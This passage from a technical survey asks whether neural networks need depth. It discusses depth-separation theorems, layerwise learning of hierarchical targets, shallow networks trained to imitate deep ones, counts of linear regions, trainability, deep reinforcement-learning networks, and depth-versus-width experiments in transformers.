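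At $d = 1024$, each layer tests about 2.1 million candidates instead of all $2^{1024}$ possible products. This is possible because the target includes short products. If the target were only the product of all the bits, no pair would correlate with it and the first layer would keep nothing. Nye and Saxe's networks had this difficulty with parity.

The theorem's sample size is polynomial but large. For deep quadratic functions, it is of order $d^{10}$ examples per layer, up to logarithms, which is more than $10^{30}$ at $d = 1024$.

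This procedure differs considerably from ordinary training. Each layer has direct access to the target value, and products of inputs replace neurons with a standard activation. One can convert the trained result into a conventional network with smooth activations and depth $\log_2 d + 3$, but gradient descent did not find that network. Ren, Wang and Lee leave end-to-end training and more standard architectures for future work.

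### The weight limit and threshold circuits

The lower bound covers only networks with very small weights. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The theorem requires this norm to be at most $d^{c_0}$, with $c_0$ below $\tfrac1{512}$ for one hidden layer and below $\tfrac1{4096}$ for two. A square matrix with standard random starting weights has a spectral norm of about 2, so with two hidden layers the theorem covers such a matrix only if $d$ exceeds $2^{4096}$.

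Without this limit, a small depth-2 network can represent deep quadratic functions. One hidden layer of $k$ ReLU neurons can compute the parity of $k$ bits exactly. A level with $d/k$ products of $k$ bits each therefore needs $d$ neurons, and all $\log_2 d$ levels together need $d\log_2 d$. At $d = 1024$, a single hidden layer of 10,240 neurons represents the function exactly.

The first layer of this network has a spectral norm of order $d$, far more than the theorem allows. The theorem also excludes ReLUs, but that matters less here because steep softplus neurons can approximate them with weights that are still polynomial. The separation therefore depends on the limit on the weights. Training might still fail to find the depth-2 network, but Ren, Wang and Lee do not prove that it does.

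The weight limit also explains why the theorem doesn't conflict with the barrier of Vardi and Shamir, who showed that separations beyond depth 4 would imply new lower bounds for threshold circuits. Their barrier concerns fixed depths and networks whose weights may be large, whereas a lower bound for networks with tiny weights implies nothing about threshold circuits. Deep quadratic functions couldn't give a circuit lower bound anyway, because they are sums of parities and each parity has a small depth-2 threshold circuit.

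Proving a similar separation for ReLU networks with polynomial weights and a target that outputs 0 or 1 would solve the open circuit problem that Krishnan and Mossel describe.

### Learning hierarchical targets

In the deep quadratic function, learning the short products helps the learner find the long ones. Other recent work studies where such help might come from in less artificial tasks.

Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, assumes that every training example has many labels, which form a hierarchy the learner doesn't know. Labels at the bottom are simple functions of the input, and every other label is a simple function of labels below it, as "car" might depend on "wheel" and "window". A simple function here is the sign of a polynomial of constant degree with moderate coefficients. Layerwise stochastic gradient descent on a residual network, whose layers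 add to a running signal instead of replacing it, learns all the labels with polynomially many examples and steps.

The hierarchy can have polynomially many levels, because any circuit of polynomial size can appear as one of the labels. Many complexity theorists believe that some of these circuits cannot be made shallow, though nobody has proved it. Earlier guarantees covered only functions computable by circuits of logarithmic depth.

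Each training example must come with all its positive labels, but real examples usually carry just one, as Daniely acknowledges. To argue that rich labels could arise naturally, the paper models a human teacher as a circuit in which each neuron depends on a few others. The teacher provides extra labels, each a majority vote over $k$ randomly chosen neurons at one level. With somewhat more than $k^2 d\log|\mathcal X|$ such labels per level, where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of possible inputs, the labels almost certainly form a learnable hierarchy. This result covers circuits that compute cryptographic functions, which would probably be impossible to learn from the final answer alone.

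Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, use only inputs and final labels. Their data come from random hierarchy models, which Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues introduced in 2024. These models start from the label and repeatedly replace each symbol with one of its $m$ possible groups of $s$ symbols. After $L$ levels the input has $s^L$ symbols, and the task is to recover the label.

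The intermediate symbols are hidden, but groups that come from the same symbol have the same statistical relation to the label, so a layer can learn to treat them as synonyms. A convolutional network with $L$ layers, trained one layer at a time by gradient descent, can learn from about $m^L$ examples. Cagnetta and colleagues conjectured from experiments and heuristic arguments that a shallow network needs about $m^{s^L}$. With $s = 2$, $m = 4$ and $L = 5$, these are 1,024 and about $2 \times 10^{19}$ examples. The separation is not yet proved, because only the upper bound for deep networks is a theorem.

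Ren, Dandi and colleagues give three conditions under which learning from the bottom up should work. The target must correlate with its own lower-level parts, that signal must be clean enough that a layer does not fit the wrong thing, and a layer that fits the signal must learn features that later layers can use. The first condition is similar to the result for the Cantor set, where gradient descent had a signal to follow only if a shallow network could do better than chance.

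*The Computational Advantage of Depth in Learning High-Dimensional Hierarchical Targets* (2025), by Yatin Dandi and colleagues, studies Gaussian inputs whose relevant dimension shrinks in stages, from $d$ to a smaller power of $d$ and finally to 1. For every constant $L$, it proposes targets that should require more than $L$ layers. Ren, Dandi and colleagues describe the guarantee for these targets as partial and conditional, and the need for depth as a conjecture.

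All these procedures train the layers separately. *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (Bruna, 2026) analyses stochastic gradient descent on all layers at once. The input is an array of Gaussian numbers with $K$ axes of length $d$. Each layer of the target takes a weighted sum along one axis, with $d$ hidden weights, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. After $K$ layers, one number is left. For three axes of length 100, the input has a million numbers and the target has only 300 weights.

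Training succeeds from a favourable random start, which occurs with a probability that doesn't shrink as $d$ grows. It then recovers the hidden weights almost perfectly from about $d^{K-1}$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 10,000 in this case. Under further conditions on the nonlinear function, Bruna also proves lower bounds on the error of shallow networks in approximating the target.

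The nonlinear function must have a nonzero average slope under Gaussian inputs. The target then correlates with a simple product of its hidden weight vectors, and this correlation guides training at first. The network being trained also has the same layers and grouping of inputs as the target, as in the random hierarchy result. Neither theorem shows that a fully connected network would learn the hierarchy on its own.

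## What experiments on trained networks show

If a shallow network of moderate width can be trained to copy a deep network that recognises speech or images, then the deep network's function doesn't need depth, at least at that accuracy and on those inputs. Failing to train such a copy is much weaker evidence that depth is needed, because suitable weights may exist that training didn't find.

When deeper networks do better, the theorems offer one explanation among several. Gradient descent may find good weights more easily in a deeper network (optimisation), or a deeper network may fit the training examples only as well as a shallower one but do better on new examples (generalisation). A task may also consist of steps that depend on one another, so that a network needs roughly one layer per step. This last explanation is close to the theorems because it gives a reason why a function might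 be hard for shallow networks, but unlike them, it predicts that harder problems should use more layers.

### What a comparison has to hold fixed

*Do Larger Fully Connected Neural Networks Generalize Better?* (2026) compares a network with one hidden layer of 120 neurons to one with three hidden layers of 500, 300 and 60. The deeper network has 561,470 parameters, 5.9 times the shallower one's 95,410. The comparison suits a study of network size, but it can't isolate the effect of depth, because any difference in results could come from the extra parameters.

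Matching the number of layers times the width isn't enough either, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width.

The networks must also be trained on the same data and with equal care. The choice of learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient step, can affect the results. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared two peak learning rates, $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and $5 \times 10^{-4}$, for a language model with a billion parameters, and the larger one gave better results throughout training. If a deep and a shallow network train best at different learning rates, using the same rate for both favours one of them.

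### Shallow networks that imitate deep ones

Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, ran the copying test on TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech used for identifying speech sounds. They trained nine networks with convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of the input, and averaged the networks' outputs. They then discarded the labels of the 1.1 million training examples and trained a network with one fully connected hidden layer to reproduce the averaged scores. Each example has 183 scores, one per class, which give this network far more information than a single correct answer would.

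| Network | Learned from | Parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 neurons | labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons | labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
| One hidden layer, 8,000 neurons | teacher's scores | 12 million | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 neurons | labels | 180 million | 23.6% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 neurons | teacher's scores | 180 million | 20.0% |
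| Single convolutional network | labels | 13 million | 19.5% |
| Teacher (nine convolutional networks) | labels | 125 million | 18.5% |

When trained on ordinary labels, the shallow network was 1.2 points worse than the three-layer one. When trained on the teacher's scores, a shallow network of the same size was slightly better than the three-layer one. A shallow network of that size could therefore match the deeper network's accuracy, but training on ordinary labels had not found the weights to do so. Ba and Caruana saw little sign that shallow networks lack capacity and attributed the gap to training and regularisation, noting that shallow networks trained on the original labels begin to overfit sooner. They concluded that, for a given number of parameters, depth "may make learning easier, but may not ...".

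The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the three-layer network learned only from labels, and a three-layer student of the same teacher might have done better. An equal error rate also doesn't mean that the two networks compute the same function. But the test does show that a shallower network of the same size can reach 21.9% on this task, so that error rate doesn't require three layers.

The image dataset CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images in ten classes, was harder. Ba and Caruana found that fully connected networks did badly on it at any depth, so they gave their shallow student one convolutional layer. The student, with 70 million parameters, reached an error of 14.2%, compared with the teacher's 11.0%.

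In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) repeated the image test with tighter controls. Ba and Caruana's student was about 30 times the size of a single teacher network, so Urban and colleagues fixed their students' sizes at 1, 3.16, 10 or 31.6 million parameters. Their teacher averaged the outputs of 16 convolutional networks and had 93.8% accuracy. Every student trained on the same altered images in the same order, and an automatic search tuned the learning rate, momentum, starting weights and layer widths separately for each design and size. Without this search, a student's failure to match the teacher could reflect poor tuning.

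For the fully connected students, the case that the theorems cover, the accuracies were:

| Hidden layers | 1 million | 3.16 million | 10 million | 31.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8% | 68.2% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 2 | 66.2% | 70.9% | 73.4% | 74.3% |
| 3 | 66.8% | 71.0% | 73.0% | 73.9% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 69.5% | 71.6% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 70.0% | 71.4% | 71.5% |

The second hidden layer clearly helps. With 31.6 million parameters, a network with one hidden layer is slightly less accurate than a network with two hidden layers and a tenth as many parameters. The Eldan–Shamir theorem would suggest a difference in this direction, but the table can't show whether one hidden layer of this size cannot reach the higher accuracy or training just fails to find the weights that would. Adding hidden layers beyond three reduced accuracy.

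Convolution mattered far more than depth or width. At 10 million parameters, a student with one convolutional layer reached 87.3% accuracy, and one with four reached 92.6%. The best fully connected student of any size reached 74.3%. Depth also helped the convolutional students. One with two convolutional layers and 1 million parameters reached 87.9%, slightly above the 87.7% reached by one with a single convolutional layer and 31.6 million parameters. Urban and colleagues concluded that networks for this task need to be both deep and convolutional. The depth-2 lower bounds don't apply directly to that finding, because a convolutional layer restricts the possible weights, and a function may need several such layers for reasons that don't affect a fully connected network.

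### Counting linear pieces

Deep networks can represent Telgarsky's sawtooth with few neurons because each layer multiplies the number of linear pieces. If trained networks used depth this way, their outputs would have far more linear pieces than the networks have neurons.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that random starting weights don't, on average, produce exponentially many linear pieces. In a fully connected ReLU network with such weights, the average number of pieces along a line segment is about proportional to the number of neurons and the length of the segment, regardless of depth. A neuron adds a bend wherever its weighted sum crosses its threshold. To add many bends, the sum has to swing back and forth over a wide range, or the threshold has to sit exactly where the swings are. Both happen at every layer of the sawtooth network.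 With random weights, the sum has a moderate slope and the threshold can fall anywhere, so each neuron adds about one bend. Adding random noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the sawtooth network's weights and biases destroyed most of its pieces.

Hanin and Rolnick then trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and counted the exact number of pieces along lines through the origin and a training image. The networks started with about one piece per neuron. The count dipped early in training, recovered, and stayed within a small constant factor of its starting value, while accuracy on new images reached 95–98%.

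In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), the same two researchers replaced some of the digit labels with random ones, because memorising noise should favour a network with many pieces. A network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons can divide a line into at least $32^3 = 32{,}768$ pieces. Along lines through the data, the trained network had roughly 96, its number of neurons, and slightly more when it had more noise to memorise. In a test with two-dimensional inputs and random binary labels, the network started with about $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$ regions. Training for 2,000 epochs raised that number by a small factor at most, until there were too many points for the network to learn.

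Depth gave no advantage in these counts. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), some of the experiments suggested that shallow networks have slightly more regions than deep ones with the same number of neurons. Hanin and Rolnick inferred that depth may be more useful for optimisation than for the range of functions it makes available.

Their theorem assumes that slopes stay moderate and thresholds stay spread out. Nothing guarantees this during training, so the evidence there comes from experiments on small networks. Training can also keep a large number of pieces if it starts with them. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, restricted the weights so that the number of pieces doubled with each layer throughout training. On convex functions of one variable, these networks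 were several orders of magnitude more accurate than networks trained from a random start. Nye and Saxe had similarly found that training kept the efficient network for parity only if it started close to it.

The position of the pieces matters as well as their number. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) found that late in training the pieces move away from the data points and gather near the boundary between classes, and that the number around the data falls more sharply in deeper networks. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) found fewer pieces around the data in networks with a stronger penalty on large weights.

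These counts are good evidence that ordinary training doesn't produce sawtooths, but they aren't evidence about the separation between depth 2 and depth 3. Eldan and Shamir's target has only about $d^2$ shells, so it changes value on the order of $d^2$ times along any ray. The depth-3 network that computes it has on the order of $d^{19/4}$ neurons, so one piece per neuron would be more than enough to produce those changes. A trained network could therefore have an ordinary number of pieces and still compute a function that no small depth-2 network can approximate.

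### When extra layers make training worse

A well-known experiment on optimisation compared plain convolutional networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) reports that the 34-layer network had higher training loss and worse accuracy. The deeper network had enough expressive power to match the shallower one, because it could copy its layers and use the extra ones to pass the signal through unchanged, but gradient descent failed to find such weights. Overfitting can't explain the result, because the loss was higher on the training data itself.

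Residual connections reversed the result. With them, a block that has learned nothing useful still passes the signal on, and the 34-layer network clearly beat the 18-layer one. *The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026) reports a smaller advantage for a 34-layer residual network, which reached 73.2% accuracy, compared with 71.8% for a plain 19-layer convolutional network. The residual network also had steadier gradients across five runs.

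Very deep fully connected networks are also hard to train. *Deep Network Trainability via Persistent Subspace Orthogonality* (2025) cites a proof that plain feedforward ReLU networks can't meet a condition that helps very deep networks train, which is that the layers together neither stretch nor shrink signals much in any direction. This limitation may explain why Urban and colleagues' fully connected student networks got worse after three hidden layers. It is also why almost every very deep network people train today has residual connections, which the separation theorems don't cover.

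### A thousand layers in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions, had typically used networks of two to five layers, and deeper ones had brought little benefit. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues used up to 1,024 layers. Their simulated robots learned to reach commanded positions without demonstrations or hand-designed rewards. The networks were built from blocks of four fully connected layers, with normalisation after each layer and a residual connection around each block.

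Increasing depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied performance by 2 to 5 on robot-arm tasks, by more than 20 on long mazes, and by more than 50 on some humanoid tasks. The gains often came in jumps. With 4 layers the humanoid threw itself towards the goal, with 16 it walked, and with 256 it got over a wall.

Width couldn't replace the extra layers. At four layers, wider networks did better than narrower ones, but in all three environments tested a network of 8 layers and width 256 beat every four-layer network, including one of width 2,048. A single network of that width has about 13 million weights, roughly 25 times as many as the 8-layer network. (The paper gives the scaling rule the wrong way round. The parameter count grows with the square of the width and in proportion to depth.)

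A better network also collects better data, because it explores more. To separate this effect from the effect of depth on learning, Wang and colleagues used three networks. A collector acted in the environment and stored its experience, while a deep and a shallow learner trained only on that stored data. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector had four layers. So depth helped even when both learners had the same data, but only if the data were rich enough.

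Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between the two learners to the deep network's greater expressive power. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a shallow network trained on the same data can also do worse if training doesn't find a good solution or if it generalises less well. A copying test like Ba and Caruana's, in which a shallow network is trained to imitate the deep one's outputs, would help to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

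Other results in the paper suggest that the benefit of depth depends heavily on the training method. Standard algorithms that learn from estimated future rewards gained nothing from going beyond four layers, and some got worse. Early tests on fixed datasets, where the agent can't explore, also showed little benefit from depth, and four-layer networks often had the highest success rate.

Later work has also matched some of the deep networks with shallower ones. *ANCRe* (2026) changed how the residual connections link the blocks, and its 16-layer networks equalled or beat ordinary 64-layer residual networks on four tasks in the same setting. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) trained the networks on sequences of three actions instead of single actions. On one hard maze, a 2-layer network trained this way did about as well as a 16-layer network trained the usual way, though on the humanoid task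 depth kept helping under both methods. Two networks can solve the same maze while computing quite different functions, so neither result proves that shallower networks could approximate the deep networks' functions. But the *ANCRe* result does show that success on its four tasks didn't require a function that small 16-layer networks can't approximate.

### How language models use their layers

A transformer, the usual design for language models, alternates attention sublayers, which move information between positions in the text, with fully connected sublayers, which process each position separately. Because a residual connection runs around each sublayer, each layer adds to a running list of numbers, and one can measure the size of its addition.

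In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied mainly Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model, on mathematical word problems. Layers in the second half changed the running list of numbers that each layer adds to much less than layers in the first half did. The researchers also skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a late layer changed the prediction for the current word, but it hardly affected what the following layers computed and had almost no effect on later words. Predictions read from intermediate layers also began to converge on the final answer around the midpoint. Late layers seem to adjust a prediction that the first half has largely made.

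Csordás and colleagues tested whether problems with more steps rely on later layers, as they should if the layers carried out successive steps of a calculation. They used questions that need several linked facts and mathematics problems of graded difficulty, with 20 examples for each level. The depth of processing didn't increase with difficulty. They also trained linear maps to predict the internal state of a large model, Qwen 2.5 14B, from that of a smaller model with fewer layers. Each layer of the large model matched best with the layer at the same relative depth in the small one, as if the large model spread the same computation over more layers.

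Other studies partly agree. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that larger models use more layers but about the same fraction of them, and that neither harder tasks nor training for long written reasoning raised the fraction. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found more flexibility in GPT-2 and Pythia models after further training on a reasoning task. When that training could change the models a lot, they used more layers for harder cases and reached plausible answers in earlier layers for easy ones. Csordás and colleagues also saw deeper processing for later steps in models they trained from scratch on mathematics. Transformers evidently can use their layers as steps, even if the large general-purpose models that Csordás and colleagues examined mostly don't.

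*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) distinguishes compositional assembly, in which each layer builds more abstract features from those below, from incremental refinement, in which layers take small steps along a smooth path. Under incremental refinement, the error typically falls as a power of the depth. Removing a layer would then reduce accuracy only slightly, far less than the exponential penalty in the theorems.

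Evidence that the later layers of a deep model contribute little doesn't refute a separation between small depths. Even if the second half of an 80-layer model only refines the output, the first half still has 40 layers, and a study of which layers matter can't show whether three could do the same job.

The case that depth helps by providing sequential steps is strongest for tasks known to involve such steps. One is recognizing regular languages, which a simple machine can do by reading a string one symbol at a time and updating its state. For this task, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2025), as cited in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025), proved an advantage for adding depth instead of width and confirmed it in experiments. Models can also get extra steps without extra layers by writing out their reasoning, because each new word requires another pass through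 the whole network.

### Depth against width at equal size

*The Depth Delusion* (2026) trained transformers of different shapes with nearly the same number of parameters. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

| Layers | Width | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2,560 | 1.21 billion | 2.847 |
| 24 | 1,792 | 1.11 billion | 2.821 |
| 48 | 1,280 | 1.08 billion | 2.839 |
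| 64 | 1,152 | 1.14 billion | 2.897 |
| 80 | 1,024 | 1.11 billion | 2.978 |

In one study, the best depth was in the middle of the range, and the loss changed by less than 1% between 12 and 48 layers. At around 3 billion parameters, 40 layers was the best of four depths from 16 to 56. Very shallow models did worse. With a little over 200 million parameters, a 2-layer model had a loss of 3.558 and an 8-layer model had a loss of 3.406. Widening the 2-layer model from 1,024 to 1,536 had not helped, as its loss went from 3.542 to 3.558. This is the pattern one would expect if a 2-layer model could not represent some useful functions, but poor training of a very wide model would look the same.

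Other comparisons fit this broad middle. The Index SLM report found that 36 layers consistently beat 9 at 1.01 billion parameters and equal computation. In *Falcon Perception* (2026), which describes a model for images and text, the two best versions at about 300 million parameters had 42 and 20 layers and scored less than one point apart. *Sliding Networks* (2026) compared residual networks on a small collection of Shakespeare's text. Increasing depth from 20 to 100 layers at nearly equal size raised the training loss slightly in all four designs, from 0.6805 to 0.6889 in one of them. The paper concludes that the effect of depth depends on the task and the training recipe.

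No theory currently predicts the best shape for a network. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that practitioners find it by testing small models and scaling up the best one. In one well-studied limit, where the width goes to infinity under a common scaling of the weights, fully connected ReLU networks of any depth behave like shallow ones. This isn't generally true of convolutional networks or transformers.

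### Plain multilayer perceptrons

Most of the recent evidence comes from networks with residual connections or attention, and much less comes from plain fully connected networks (multilayer perceptrons). *Rethinking the Stability-Plasticity Trade-off in Continual Learning from an Architectural Perspective* (2025) compared three multilayer perceptrons, each with about 1.9 million parameters, on five digit-recognition tasks learned one after another.

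| Depth | Width | Accuracy on new tasks | Forgetting of old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,050 | 79.2% | 26.8% |
| 4 | 800 | 84.2% | 42.1% |
| 5 | 680 | 87.4% | 59.3% |

The deeper networks learned each new task better and forgot the old ones faster. Accuracy varies by around five points between task orders, so the accuracy differences between depths are within the noise, but the differences in forgetting are much larger. One hidden layer is also enough for digit recognition, so the effects of depth here probably don't come from changes in which functions the network can represent.

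*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) comes closer to what the theorems are about. The study trains networks from random starts on a target that combines three simple stripe patterns, and counts how often the trained network computes the patterns separately and then combines them. This happened most often at width 6, the smallest width that allows such a solution, and less and less often as the width grew. Networks with two to four hidden layers did best. With ten runs per setting the percentages are rough, but the trend with width is a reason not to read the theorems as a description of training, because wider networks can represent the compositional solution just as well but learned it less often in these runs.
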